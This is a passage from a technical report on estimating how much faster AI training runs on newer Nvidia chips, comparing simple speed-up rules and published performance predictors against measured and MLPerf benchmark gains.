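| Memory | 20 | 1.64 | 12.2 | 27% |
| Network | 20 | 1.5 | 13.3 | 30% |
| Total | 100 | – | 44.4 | 100% |

The additive rule gives a speed-up of 100 ÷ 44.4, or about 2.25. The geometric mean with the same weights gives about 2.4, and the ratio of peak FLOPs alone gives 3.17. Perfect overlap would also give 3.17, because arithmetic takes longest on both chips and would therefore determine the total time.

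The additive result is close to the 2.2-fold gain that Fernandez and colleagues measured between these chips, but this doesn't confirm the shares. Shares of 60% for compute, 5% for memory and 35% for the network give 2.21, which fits just as well. The calculations above for a 70-billion-parameter model also suggest that a 20% share for memory is high when a large dense model trains in BF16.

Using the ratio of achievable matrix-multiplication rates (about 2.9) instead of the ratio of peak FLOPs lowers the estimate from 2.25 to 2.16. Most plausible changes to the shares would change the estimate more.

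### Why the geometric mean is never lower

With the same weights, the geometric mean is always at least as high as the additive result. The proof uses the fact that the logarithm of a weighted average is never smaller than the weighted average of the logarithms. Applied to 1/rc, 1/rm and 1/rn, this gives

ln(fc/rc + fm/rm + fn/rn) ≥ −(fc × ln rc + fm × ln rm + fn × ln rn)

The left side is minus the logarithm of the additive speed-up, and the right side is minus the logarithm of the geometric mean. The additive speed-up therefore can't be higher than the geometric mean. The two are equal only if all the ratios with a nonzero share are equal.

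The additive rule and the geometric mean differ by about 6% for the A100 and the H100, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the shares. The difference grows quickly when the three ratios are far apart. The H20 has 0.15 times the H100's compute, about 1.2 times its memory bandwidth and the same NVLink. With the 60/20/20 shares, the additive rule gives the H20 a speed of 0.23 times the H100's, and the geometric mean gives 0.33, which is 45% higher.

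The geometric mean can greatly overestimate the training speed-up when compute improves much more than bandwidth. Suppose a new chip has 100 times the compute of the old one and the same bandwidths. With the 60/20/20 weights, the geometric mean gives a speed-up of almost 16. But the old chip spent 40% of its time on memory and the network, and the new chip would still need all of that time, so the speed-up can't exceed 2.5 unless more of the work overlaps. The additive rule gives 2.46.

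### How bandwidth comes to dominate

In the A100–H100 example, the compute share of step time falls from 60% to 43% because compute improved more than bandwidth did. A further increase in FLOP/s therefore speeds up training less. Doubling compute alone would make training 1.43 times as fast on the A100 but only 1.27 times as fast on the H100, where even unlimited compute would make it no more than 1.74 times as fast.

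If compute keeps growing faster than bandwidth, this repeats with each generation. Kundu and colleagues simulated this for a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,024 GPUs, improving the chips' manufacturing process in steps from 12 nanometres to 1. Training time fell steeply at first, then levelled off beyond 5 nanometres because the model's layers had become limited by memory bandwidth. Raising that bandwidth from 1 to 1.9 TB/s cut training time substantially, but raising it further, to 2.6 and 3.3 TB/s, did not help because the network had become the limit. Increasing the bandwidth between servers from 100 to 400 GB/s shortened training again.

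Fernandez and colleagues concluded from their comparison of GPU generations that faster computation will improve throughput only marginally without better networks and more memory. "Marginally" understates the gain in the illustrative example, where the next doubling of compute still raises speed by 27%, but it fits a large cluster better. On their 2,048-chip cluster, throughput per chip fell 37% while arithmetic time per chip stayed the same, so waiting for the network must have taken up at least 37% of each step. If an exchange already takes longer than the arithmetic that runs alongside it, faster arithmetic doesn't shorten that part of the step.

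The historical growth rates support the argument up to 2023. Epoch AI estimates that peak FLOP/s doubled every 2.3 years (90% interval 2.1–2.6) and memory bandwidth about every 4.1 years (roughly 3–5), which is growth of about 35% and 18% per year. The ratio of compute to memory bandwidth therefore doubled about every five years. *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024), an update from Epoch AI, gives the same rate for compute.

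Epoch AI fitted no trend for interconnect bandwidth. PCI Express, the standard link between a chip and its host computer, went from 32 GB/s in 2011 to 128 GB/s in 2023, doubling every six years. Dedicated links are much faster. The H100's NVLink, for example, has seven times the bandwidth of its PCI Express connection.

At these rates, ten years would bring about 20 times the compute and 5.4 times the memory bandwidth. If network bandwidth grew as fast as memory bandwidth, the successor to a chip with the 60/20/20 shares would be just under 10 times as fast, and compute would take up only 29% of its step. The 2.3-year doubling time is for 32-bit arithmetic and leaves out the gains from smaller number formats. On average, the chips in the dataset ran 16-bit matrix operations about 8 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Halving the bits per number also halves the bytes to move, but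 that is a much smaller gain.

### Blackwell and Vera Rubin

More recent chips don't follow the historical pattern. The table gives specification ratios for three successive pairs of Nvidia chips, with separate columns for links within a scale-up group and links between groups.

| Chips and format | Compute | Memory | Scale-up network | Scale-out network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 to H100, BF16 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
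| H100 to B200, BF16 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| B200 to Vera Rubin, BF16 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| B200 to Vera Rubin, FP8 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 4.5 |

From the H100 to the B200, memory bandwidth grew as fast as BF16 compute, and NVLink bandwidth grew almost as fast. Applied to the H100's shares in the worked example (43% compute, 27% memory and 30% network), the additive rule gives a speed-up of 2.2, almost the same as the compute ratio. The compute share falls only slightly, from 43% to 41%.

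This holds only if the network time is spent on NVLink. If all of it is spent on the links between servers, which didn't get faster, the speed-up falls to 1.7 and the network takes up half of the B200's step time. In practice both kinds of link matter, and the formula can have a term for each, with its own share and ratio.

Memory bandwidth increases more than BF16 compute from the B200 to Vera Rubin. Applying the rule again, with all network time on NVLink, gives a BF16 speed-up of 1.9 over the B200. Memory's share of the step time falls from 25% to 20% and compute's share rises slightly, from 41% to 43%, so bandwidth doesn't account for more of the step than it did on the B200.

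In FP8 it does. With the same starting shares, the compute ratio from the B200 to Vera Rubin is 3.9, but the predicted speed-up is only 2.4, and compute drops to 26% of the step time. This estimate is probably too high, because a B200 training in FP8 spends less of its time on arithmetic than the starting shares assume. If FP8 halves the B200's compute time and leaves the rest unchanged, the predicted speed-up falls to 2.2.

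Using Nvidia's preliminary bandwidth figures for Rubin, which it later cut, would have made the BF16 estimate about 10% higher.

Over the six years from the A100 to Vera Rubin, BF16 compute doubled about every 1.6 years, memory bandwidth every 1.9 and NVLink bandwidth every 2.6. All three grew faster than Epoch AI's trend for compute or nearly as fast, partly because the newer packages hold two dies. Among these flagship chips, NVLink bandwidth has fallen much further behind compute than memory bandwidth has. Memory bandwidth is therefore not always the specification that lags most, so a comparison should use ratios calculated for the specific pair of chips and number format.

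### How much the shares matter

Published estimates of the network's share vary widely. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* shows communication taking between 20% and 50% of GPT-3's training time across several GPU generations. *Hiding Communication Cost in Distributed LLM Training via Micro-batch Co-execution* (2024) reports 55% for a 39-billion-parameter Llama model that used tensor parallelism and split long texts between chips. It reports about 34% for a 31-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with expert parallelism.

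The next table applies the additive rule to a range of communication shares, including those two. It divides the remaining time three to one between compute and memory, as in the worked example.

| Compute / memory / network shares on the old chip | A100 to H100 | H100 to B200, network time on NVLink | H100 to B200, network time between servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 3.17 | 2.28 | 2.28 |
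| 80 / 10 / 10 | 2.63 | 2.25 | 2.03 |
| 60 / 20 / 20 | 2.25 | 2.23 | 1.83 |
| 49 / 16 / 34 | 2.07 | 2.19 | 1.59 |
| 40 / 30 / 30 | 1.97 | 2.22 | 1.66 |
| 34 / 11 / 55 | 1.85 | 2.13 | 1.34 |

For the A100 and the H100, getting the compute share wrong by 20 percentage points changes the estimate by 13–17%. How the rest is divided between memory and network hardly matters, because those two ratios are nearly equal. For the H100 and the B200, the shares make a large difference if the network time is spent between servers, but almost none if it is spent on NVLink, where all three ratios are between 2.0 and 2.4. Calculating the ratios first therefore shows how carefully the shares need to be estimated.

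The shares can vary between training runs on the same chip. Kundu and colleagues found that the way engineers split the model can strongly affect how speed scales from one GPU generation to the next, because it changes the balance between compute and communication. In *Comprehensive Performance Modeling and System Design Insights for Foundation Models*, Subramanian, Rrapaj and colleagues (2024) modelled training a GPT-style model with a trillion parameters. The model needed large groups of chips joined by fast links only at the scale of pretraining, and depended less on memory capacity and bandwidth. They attribute the gains from the A100 to the H200 and B200 mainly to faster matrix units and networks. The worked example sets the network and memory shares equal, but for a large pretraining run the network share should probably be larger.

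### Partial overlap

Suppose the 60, 20 and 20 milliseconds in the A100 example are the total times for each kind of work, some of which can overlap. The A100's step then takes between 60 milliseconds, with perfect overlap, and 100, with none. The H100's takes between 18.9 and 44.4. If software saves half the time that perfect overlap would save on each chip, the steps take 80 and 31.7 milliseconds, and the speed-up is 2.5. The additive rule gives 2.25, and perfect overlap gives 3.17.

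The speed-up stays between the two rules' predictions when each chip saves the same fraction of the time it could save. It can fall outside them if the fractions differ. For example, if the A100 saves 80% of the time it could and the H100 only 40%, their steps take 68 and 34.2 milliseconds, and the speed-up is just under 2.0.

Such a drop is plausible because faster arithmetic leaves less time for communication to overlap with it. For example, a training step might have 90 milliseconds of arithmetic and a 40-millisecond exchange, 30 milliseconds of which overlap with the arithmetic. The chip waits for the remaining 10, so a profiler (software that records what a chip is doing) would attribute 90% of the step to compute and 10% to the network. With these shares, the additive rule gives an A100-to-H100 speed-up of 2.85.

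But the H100 finishes the overlapping arithmetic in 9.5 milliseconds instead of 30, while the exchange still takes 26.7. It therefore waits 17.2 milliseconds, longer than the old chip did, even though its links are 1.5 times as fast. The whole step takes 45.6 milliseconds, so the true speed-up is 2.2. The additive rule predicts too large a speed-up when compute grows faster than bandwidth and the shares include only the time the old chip spent waiting.

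Memory traffic can cause the same error. An operation that performs 200 FLOPs per byte is limited by compute on the A100, whose ridge point is 153, but by memory bandwidth on the H100, whose ridge point is 295. It runs at up to 312 teraFLOP/s on the A100 and 670 teraFLOP/s on the H100 (200 FLOPs per byte × 3.35 TB/s), a speed-up of 2.1. The additive rule would treat its time as compute time and predict a speed-up of 3.17.

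More detailed models avoid this by estimating the time for each operation in the step separately. Subramanian and colleagues take the larger of the compute and memory times for each operation, then add any communication time that doesn't overlap with other work. This mixture of the two rules suits the hardware, because a chip can load data for a matrix multiplication while it computes, but a normalization usually has to finish before the next multiplication can start. Their program then tries every way of splitting the model and picks the fastest, so the estimate for a new chip doesn't assume a layout that suited the old one.

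Overlapping computation and communication also slows both down. *MoFa* (2025), a performance model for pretraining, includes a slowdown factor for each. For example, if both run 10% slower while they overlap, so that each task takes 10% longer, 60 milliseconds of arithmetic and a 20-millisecond exchange take 62 milliseconds together, compared with 60 if overlapping caused no slowdown and 80 with no overlap.

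Performance models at this level of detail can be accurate. Kundu and colleagues predicted published step times for AI models of 22 billion to 1 trillion parameters on 8 to 3,072 A100s, with all errors below 10%. They knew the batch size and exact layout of each run, which data sheets don't provide.

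## Extrapolating from one benchmark

Forecasters rarely know how much of a training step is spent on compute, memory and the network. They usually have one published result, either a throughput on a known chip or a speed-up between two known chips. If they have a throughput, they calculate MFU and multiply it by the new chip's peak FLOP/s. If they have a speed-up, they look for time shares that reproduce it under the additive rule, then apply those shares to the new chip's specification ratios.

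Scaling by MFU can produce large errors. In the tests by Fernandez and colleagues, assuming the H100 had the same MFU as the A100 would have overestimated the H100's speed by 46%. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2021) tried a similar calculation with DCGAN, a network that generates images, in *A Runtime-Based Computational Performance Predictor for Deep Neural Network Training*. They timed one training step on Nvidia's T4 and scaled the time to other GPUs by peak FLOPs. Every prediction was off by at least 42.5%, and the worst was off by 64.9%.

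MFU doesn't determine the time shares either. A run has an MFU of 40% if it spends 57% of each step on matrix multiplication at 70% of peak speed, or 80% of each step at 50% of peak speed. Removing everything except the multiplications would make training 1.75 times as fast in the first case, but only 1.25 times as fast in the second.

### Three sets of shares that fit the same speed-up

In the worked example for the A100 and the H100, shares of 60% compute, 20% memory and 20% network gave a speed-up of 2.25. Suppose instead that we had measured the 2.25 speed-up and did not know the shares. Shares of 63% compute and 37% network, with no time spent on memory, would fit it just as well, and so would 56% compute and 44% memory, with no time spent on the network.

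These sets of shares give different predictions for the H200, which has 1.43 times the H100's memory bandwidth. With the 56/44/0 shares, a step that takes 100 milliseconds on the A100, 44 of them for memory, takes 44.5 milliseconds on the H100, 26.8 of them for memory. The H200 cuts the memory time to 18.8 milliseconds and the whole step to 36.4, which makes training 22% faster if nothing else changes. The 60/20/20 shares predict a gain of 9%, and the 63/0/37 shares predict none.

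The table adds two chips. The H800 matches the H100 in compute and memory bandwidth but has only 0.44 times its NVLink bandwidth. All network time is spent on NVLink.

| Compute / memory / network shares on the A100 | A100 to H100 | H100 to H200 | H100 to H800 | H100 to B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 20 / 20 | 2.25 | 1.09 | 0.73 | 2.21 |
| 63 / 0 / 37 | 2.25 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 2.11 |
| 56 / 44 / 0 | 2.25 | 1.22 | 1.00 | 2.34 |

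The choice of shares matters most for the H200 and the H800, each of which differs from the H100 mainly in one kind of bandwidth. It matters less for the B200, whose three ratios are similar.

One measured speed-up can't determine the three shares because there are only two constraints on them, that they sum to 1 and that they reproduce the speed-up. The compute share is still fairly well determined, at 56–63%, but the split between memory and network could be almost anything because their ratios, 1.64 and 1.5, are so similar. A 5% error in the measured speed-up of 2.25 would also move the compute share by about 7 percentage points.

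A forecaster can still calculate the full range of predictions from two sets of shares, 63/0/37 and 56/44/0. Every other set that fits is a mixture of these two, and the predicted step time changes linearly between them, so these two give the highest and lowest predictions.

Knowing the model can narrow the range. The estimate for a large dense model in BF16 put memory's share of the forward pass at about 5%. If that holds for the whole step on the A100, the shares that fit the benchmark are about 62% compute, 5% memory and 33% interconnect, and the predicted gain on the H200 is only 2%. The 14% gain measured in fine-tuning is within the wider range, but the H200's larger memory may explain part of it.

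### Measurements that would separate them

Under the additive rule, one more well-chosen measurement is enough. Running the same job on an H200 gives memory's share of the H100's step directly:

memory share = (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up) ÷ (1 − 1 ÷ 1.43)

A gain of 9% implies a share of 27%. The test has to be precise, because a 3% error in the speed-up changes the share by about 10 percentage points. The batch, layout and chips' power must also stay the same. A run on an H800 would measure the network share in the same way. A run on a B200 would help much less, because the three predictions for it differ by only 11%.

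Engineers who have only H100s can switch off the exchanges between chips for a few test steps to measure how much time the exchanges add, though the model learns nothing useful in those steps. The step would become 30% shorter with the 60/20/20 shares, 55% shorter with 63/0/37, and no shorter with 56/44/0. Lowering the chip's clock speed by 10% is easier but would do little to distinguish the three sets. They give similar compute shares, so the step would lengthen by 4.4–5.0% with any of them.

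A profiler provides the most detail because it records how long each operation takes, but its shares can mislead when communication overlaps with arithmetic.

### Scaling each operation's measured time

Yu and colleagues built a program called Habitat that runs one training step on a GPU the user already has and times each operation. It then uses these times to predict how long each operation would take on the target GPU, and adds up the predictions.

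For simple operations, which run the same code on both GPUs, Habitat uses the formula

new time = old time ÷ (bandwidth ratio^γ × compute ratio^(1 − γ))

The compute ratio comes from the clock speed and the number of thread blocks (groups of parallel threads) that each GPU can run at once. The exponent γ measures how strongly memory limits the operation on the target GPU. It is close to 1 for operations that do very little arithmetic per byte, 0.5 at the ridge point, and close to 0 for operations that do a great deal of arithmetic per byte.

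For example, an operation with half the ridge point's intensity has a γ of 0.75. If it takes 10 milliseconds on the old GPU, and the new one has 2 times the bandwidth and 1.5 times the compute, the predicted time is 5.4 milliseconds. The predicted speedup is a weighted geometric mean of the bandwidth and compute ratios. Habitat calculates it separately for each operation and then adds the predicted times, so an operation that barely speeds up still adds nearly its full original time to the total.

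Matrix multiplications and convolutions need another method because Nvidia's libraries use different code for them on different GPUs. Habitat uses small neural networks to predict how long these operations take. The networks' inputs are the operation's dimensions and the target GPU's memory size, memory bandwidth, core count and peak FLOP/s. Yu and colleagues trained the networks on roughly 90,000 to 156,000 configurations of each operation, timed on six GPUs.

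The tests of Habitat used the same six GPUs, all released before the A100, and five models for image recognition, translation and image generation. The average error in step time was 11.8% over all 30 pairs of GPUs. Errors for individual operations were larger, averaging 18.0% for the neural networks and 29.8% for the formula, so some of them cancelled out in the total. The neural networks had been trained on data from the same GPUs, though not on the test configurations. All tests used a single GPU, so they don't show whether Habitat can predict the effect of links between chips.

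### Predicting speed on unseen chips

In *Forecasting GPU Performance for Deep Learning Training and Inference*, Lee, Phanishayee and Mahajan (2024) tested Habitat and their own predictor, NeuSight, on GPUs missing from the training data. They trained both predictors on measurements from five Nvidia GPUs, the newest of which was the 40 GB A100, and tested them on the H100, the smaller L4 and the 80 GB A100.

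Habitat's average error on the unseen GPUs was 724%, and its largest was 4,530%. A linear regression that inferred each GPU's speed from its memory bandwidth had an average error of 94%. NeuSight's average error was 8.1%, with a maximum of 28.2%. A plain roofline calculation, which needs no training data, had an average error of about 32% for training across all the Nvidia GPUs tested, old and new, compared with 726% for Habitat and 58% for the regression.

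NeuSight does better because its neural networks predict only a utilization and leave the rest to formulas. It divides an operation's output into tiles and calculates how many rounds, or waves, the GPU's cores need to process them. For example, an output matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers has 1,024 tiles of 128 by 128, which take ten waves on an A100's 108 cores and eight on an H100's 132. The roofline gives the highest possible speed, and NeuSight multiplies it by

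utilization = α − β ÷ number of waves

The neural networks output α and β, both between 0 and 1. If α is 0.9 and β is 0.4, for instance, utilization is 85% for eight waves. Utilization is always below 100%, so NeuSight can't predict a speed above the roofline. Habitat's neural networks predict a time directly, so they can give an impossible answer for a chip unlike those in the training data.

The 8.1% error comes from a fairly easy test. The largest model had 5.3 billion parameters, each model ran on one GPU, and the training measurements used 32-bit numbers. The two A100 versions differ only in their memory. NeuSight's average error was 13% in a separate test of 16-bit matrix multiplication on the H100's tensor cores. It was 15.7% for training on AMD's MI250, even though the tested half of that chip has the same listed specifications as the MI210 in the training data.

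Errors in step times don't translate directly into errors in relative speed. Lee and colleagues also predicted training times for GPT2-Large, a 774-million-parameter model, on servers with four A100s or four H100s. The table compares the resulting speed-ups for three ways of splitting the work.

| Parallelism | Error in A100 time | Error in H100 time | Measured speed-up | Predicted speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
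| Data | +12.9% | +9.9% | 2.32 | 2.38 |
| Tensor | +8.4% | +8.0% | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Pipeline | +10.3% | +2.0% | 2.51 | 2.71 |

All six predicted times are too long, so taking ratios cancels much of the error. The predicted speed-up is off by 3% for data parallelism, 8% for pipeline parallelism and almost nothing for tensor parallelism. Using the ratio of peak 32-bit FLOPs, 3.4, as the estimate would have overstated the speed-up by 37–49%.

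If the predicted time is too short for one chip and too long for the other, the errors compound in the speed ratio. For inference with the language model BERT-Large, NeuSight's predicted time was 14.6% too short on the L4 and 23.4% too long on the H100. The H100 was 5.9 times as fast as the L4 in the measurements but only 4.1 times as fast in the prediction, an error of 31%. An average error of 8% in predicted times therefore doesn't guarantee an error below 8% in the speed ratio.

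### Running small tests on the new chip

Someone with brief access to a new chip can measure its basic operations without porting a whole model to it. *Centimani* (Xie, Emani and colleagues, 2024) used this approach for four non-GPU accelerators: the SambaNova SN30, Graphcore Bow-IPU, Cerebras CS-2 and Habana Gaudi2.

The predictor first estimates how much memory the model needs and chooses the largest batch that fits. It then calculates the time for common operations from short tests on the accelerator, and for other operations from a roofline model. Finally, it adds data loading and communication time and subtracts any overlap. Its chosen batch size matched the best one found by hand in 19 of 24 cases.

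Throughput predictions based on short tests on the chip itself had an average error of 6.9% for six models on single devices and 9.6% for U-Net, an image model, on two to eight devices. Applying a GPU's utilization to the other chips' peaks gave an average error of 62%, and using the most similar published benchmark gave 43%. The short tests were thus far more informative than a complete benchmark on a different chip, but they can't help with a chip that hasn't shipped.

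### Models of whole training runs

Estimating the speed of large runs also requires a model of how the chips work together. *Calculon* (Isaev, McDonald and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that takes the language model, the hardware and the way engineers split the work among chips as inputs. It calculates the time for each layer's operations and for communication that doesn't overlap with them, and it can search for the best way to split the work. According to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which extends the program to mixture-of-experts models, the program's predictions were within 10% of measured performance for models of 22 billion to 1 trillion parameters on an A100 supercomputer.

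Calculon needs efficiency factors for the hardware as well as data-sheet figures. Lee and colleagues note that tools of this kind normally get them by running representative workloads on the target GPU. A forecaster has to guess these factors for an untested chip, which brings back much of the uncertainty of the simpler methods.

Kundu and colleagues use a hierarchical roofline, which accounts for each matrix multiplication's arithmetic and its traffic at several levels of memory, including the on-chip caches. Their 11 predictions for A100 clusters have an average error of 4.8%, and none of the predicted times is longer than the measured one. The model in *DFModel* (2024) also overestimates performance, by about 10% on average. The paper's explanation, which fits the A100 results too, is that simple analytical models leave out delays such as starting each operation, logging and saving checkpoints.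 If these delays take up a similar fraction of the step on both chips, they largely cancel in the speed ratio.

Kundu and colleagues only projected training times for the H100, H200 and B200, and compared the projected gains with Nvidia's figures. The accuracy of their A100 predictions therefore doesn't show how well the model predicts training on those newer chips.

Karfakis and colleagues provide the most detailed breakdown of errors for their simulator, RAPID-LLM, which they fitted to 31 of their 124 test cases. The fitted compute efficiency was 100% for the A100 but 85% for the H100, which they attribute to effects such as the H100 slowing down when it gets hot. Fitting the simulator only to A100s would have overestimated the H100's compute speed by 18%.

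The average error was 9.9% for dense models on 64 to 3,072 A100s, 13.2% for dense models on 8 to 64 H100s with sharded data parallelism, and 6.7% for mixture-of-experts models on 64 to 1,024 H100s. The fitting didn't use either set of H100 training runs, so those two errors measure accuracy on new workloads. It did include text generation on the H100, so they don't measure accuracy on an unseen chip.

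A wrong assumption about the layout can matter more than the details of the chip. Karfakis and colleagues tried another program, llm-analysis, on the same dense A100 runs and found an average error of 68.2%. The program assumed that the chips gathered weights from each other in every layer, although each copy of the model already had its own weights. Removing that assumption cut the error to 15.8%.

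The next table separates tests on known chips from tests on unseen ones. A chip is "known" if the developers used measurements from it to build or adjust the predictor.

| Predictor | Workload | Test chips | Known or unseen | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat | Five small models, one GPU | Six older Nvidia GPUs | Known | 11.8% |
| Habitat, retrained | Six language models, one GPU | H100, L4, A100 80 GB | Unseen | 724% |
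| NeuSight | Six language models, one GPU | H100, L4, A100 80 GB | Unseen | 8.1% |
| Centimani | Six models, one device | Four non-GPU accelerators | Known, from short tests | 6.9% |
| Calculon | Dense language models | A100 cluster | Known | Within 10% |
| Kundu and colleagues' model | Dense language models | 8–3,072 A100s | Known | 4.8% |
| RAPID-LLM | Dense language models | 64–3,072 A100s | Known | 9.9% |
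| RAPID-LLM | Dense language models | 8–64 H100s | Known | 13.2% |
| RAPID-LLM | Mixture-of-experts models | 64–1,024 H100s | Known | 6.7% |

None of these tests covers training on a large cluster of chips that were not used to develop the predictor, which is the case that matters most to forecasters. Lee and colleagues predicted GPT-3 training times for up to 3,840 servers with eight H100s each, but had no cluster of that size to test these predictions on.

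Newer tools cover more of the system. *MLSYSIM* (2026) presents an analytical model built around 22 limits on machine-learning systems and reports that Calculon covers only two or three of them. Wider coverage helps with planning a data centre, but a comparison of two chips still depends on the efficiency assumed for the new one.

### What changes between the benchmark and the target run

The training run a forecaster wants to predict usually differs from the benchmark in more ways than the chip used. The table shows the usual direction of the resulting error. The last column assumes that the new chip improves more in compute than in bandwidth.

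| Change from benchmark to target | Predicted throughput | Predicted speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Dense model to mixture of experts | Too high | Too high |
| Short texts to long texts | Too high | Too low, unless chips split the texts |
| BF16 to FP8 or FP4, scaled by peak FLOPs | Too high | Too high |
| Small cluster to large cluster | Too high | Too high |
| Mature software to a new chip's first software | Too high | Too high |
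| Old software to improved software | Too low | Either |

Model shape can change the result a lot even on one type of chip. Using the MFU of the dense *Deep Ignorance* models to predict the speed of the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-235B on H100s would give an estimate 75% too high.

Model size also affects how much a larger scale-up group speeds up training. Wang and colleagues calculated step times for two dense models on large H100 clusters, varying the number of chips in each scale-up group. Going from 8 to 256 chips per group cut the step time by 30.6% for a 146-billion-parameter model. For a trillion-parameter model, the gains levelled off above 32 chips per group. A benchmark of the larger model would therefore understate how much the smaller one gains from a larger group.

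Going from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens per text multiplies the 70-billion-parameter model's work per token by two to three, so throughput predicted from the short texts is too high by the same factor. The extra work is mostly attention arithmetic, which favors chips with much more compute. If the texts are so long that chips have to split them, the added communication between chips reduces this advantage.

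Scaling the GB200's BF16 speed by the ratio of its FP8 and BF16 peaks would have overestimated its FP8 speed in Nvidia's tests by 64%. Extrapolating to a different format and a different chip at the same time adds to the uncertainty. Yu and colleagues combined Habitat with a method for predicting the speedup from mixed precision, which uses 16-bit numbers for part of the work. The average error was 16.1%, compared with 10.7% when they applied that method to times measured on the target GPU.

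Network bandwidth can suddenly start to affect training speed as a cluster grows. Karfakis and colleagues simulated training Llama 3.1 405B on A100s with two scale-out networks, one twice as fast as the other. Training speed was the same on both up to 2,048 chips, but at 4,096 chips training took 1.64 times as long on the slower network. A benchmark on 2,048 chips would not have shown this difference.

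The benefit of faster scale-out links depends on how the chips are grouped as well as on the size of the cluster. In calculations by Wang and colleagues for a trillion-parameter model, raising scale-out bandwidth from 100 to 400 gigabits per second improved the step time by 35.9% with eight-chip groups, but by only 8.0% with 256-chip groups. An estimate based on the network's share of training time on eight-GPU servers would therefore exaggerate the benefit of faster scale-out links for chips in much larger groups.

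Batch size often changes along with the chip. Kundu and colleagues projected that the H200 would train GPT-3 three times as fast as the H100, far more than its faster memory could explain. They had also raised the batch from 1,024 to 4,096 texts to use the H200's larger memory. The threefold speedup therefore comes from both the chip and the larger batch, and would be much too high an estimate for a run that keeps the old batch.

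Software updates can change the speed of one chip more than another. Karfakis and colleagues cite a text-generation test on an H100 in which throughput changed by up to 11% between two versions of Nvidia's software. Lee and colleagues timed GPT2-Large processing text before and after fusing some of its operations. Fusion sped up the L4 by 44%, the H100 by 23% and the A100 by 12%, so the H100 went from 2.5 to 2.7 times as fast as the A100.

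## Testing the estimates on successive Nvidia generations

Once a new chip has public benchmark results, anyone can compare its measured gain over the old chip with the gain estimated from its data sheet. The main source of such results for training is MLPerf Training, a set of tests that the engineering consortium MLCommons runs about twice a year. The November 2026 round, v6.1, was the first to include Vera Rubin.

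### What MLPerf Training measures

MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* page defines the benchmark as a measure of how fast a system can train a model to a target quality. Chip makers, server makers and cloud companies run the tests on their own machines and submit the times, which other participants review. In the closed division, everyone trains the same model on the same data to the same target, within limits on settings such as batch size. The open division allows more changes. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025) describes the tests as full-system tests of models, software and hardware, so a result reflects the whole cluster and how engineers tuned it, not just the chip.

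Time to train combines throughput with the amount of text the model needs:

time to train = tokens needed to reach the target ÷ (tokens per second per chip × number of chips)

The number of tokens needed depends on the batch size and the learning schedule. The server maker HPE gives an extreme example from the open division in the participant statements that MLCommons collected for the June 2026 round, v6.0. HPE trained Llama 3.1 405B on one rack of GB300s in 475 minutes. Shortening the warm-up, the opening steps in which the learning rate rises gradually, cut this to 158 minutes. Using a smaller batch as well cut it to 50 minutes. The rack was the same each time, so nearly all of the 9.5-fold speedup came from needing fewer tokens.

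The closed division limits this effect. MLCommons (2026) describes the rules for the DeepSeek-V3 test, introduced in June. The model trains on texts of 4,096 tokens until its loss on held-out text falls to 3.6. Each batch must contain at least 15,360 texts, or 63 million tokens. The model runs efficiently with far smaller batches, but MLCommons set this minimum to prevent "hero runs" at sizes that no developer would use for large-scale pretraining.

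The test starts from a partly trained model. In early trials, tokens were spread unevenly over the experts for about half of the run, so MLCommons first trained the model for 50 steps to even them out. Tokens are now balanced for more than 98% of the timed run. This makes the timed run more like the middle of a long pretraining run, but it also strains the network less than uneven traffic would.

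The test is also very short. In June, 256 GB300s finished it in 27.6 minutes. They would have processed 2.7 billion tokens, or about 43 batches of the minimum size, at 6,338 tokens per second per chip, the best throughput Nvidia has published for this chip and model. Hardware failures and restarts, which took up much of Beam's calendar time, hardly affect a run this short.

If two clusters have the same number of chips and use the same batch and schedule, the ratio of their times is a good estimate of their relative throughput. Comparisons between clusters of different sizes are less reliable, because larger clusters often use larger batches.

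### Specification ratios and measured gains

The table uses the closest comparisons available for each change of generation. The first two rows come from the throughput tests by Fernandez and colleagues and by Nvidia's Megatron Core team, and the rest come from MLPerf. All ratios are for the number formats shown. "Probably" marks a format inferred from the recipes Nvidia used in the same or an earlier round.

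| Chips | Job | Format and software | Compute | Memory | Scale-up | Scale-out | Measured gain | Rule supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 to H100 | Llama 2 pretraining | BF16, same study | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 | Additive |
| H100 to GB200 | Qwen3-235B, 256 chips | BF16, tuned for each chip | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.4 | All three fit |
| H100 to B200 | Llama 2 70B fine-tuning, 8 chips | FP8 to FP4 (probably), two years of software | 4.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 | – | 3.6 | Unclear |
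| GB200 to GB300 | DeepSeek-V3, 256 chips | FP8 (probably), same round | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | None by itself |
| GB300 to Vera Rubin | DeepSeek-V3, 1,024 chips | FP8 (probably), same round | 3.5 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 1.9 | Additive, but too high |
| GB300 to Vera Rubin | Llama 3.1 8B, 72 chips | FP4 (probably), same round | 2.3 | 2.4 | 1.7 | – | 1.6 | None |

The A100–H100 row is the clearest evidence for the additive rule. Compute grew about twice as much as bandwidth, so the rules give very different predictions. Lee and colleagues' tests of GPT2-Large showed a similar gain.

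The BF16 comparison of the H100 and the GB200 doesn't show which rule is most accurate, because all three give estimates within 5% of the measured gain. With the worked example's shares for the H100, the additive rule and the geometric mean both give 2.3, and perfect overlap gives 2.5 if arithmetic is the bottleneck.

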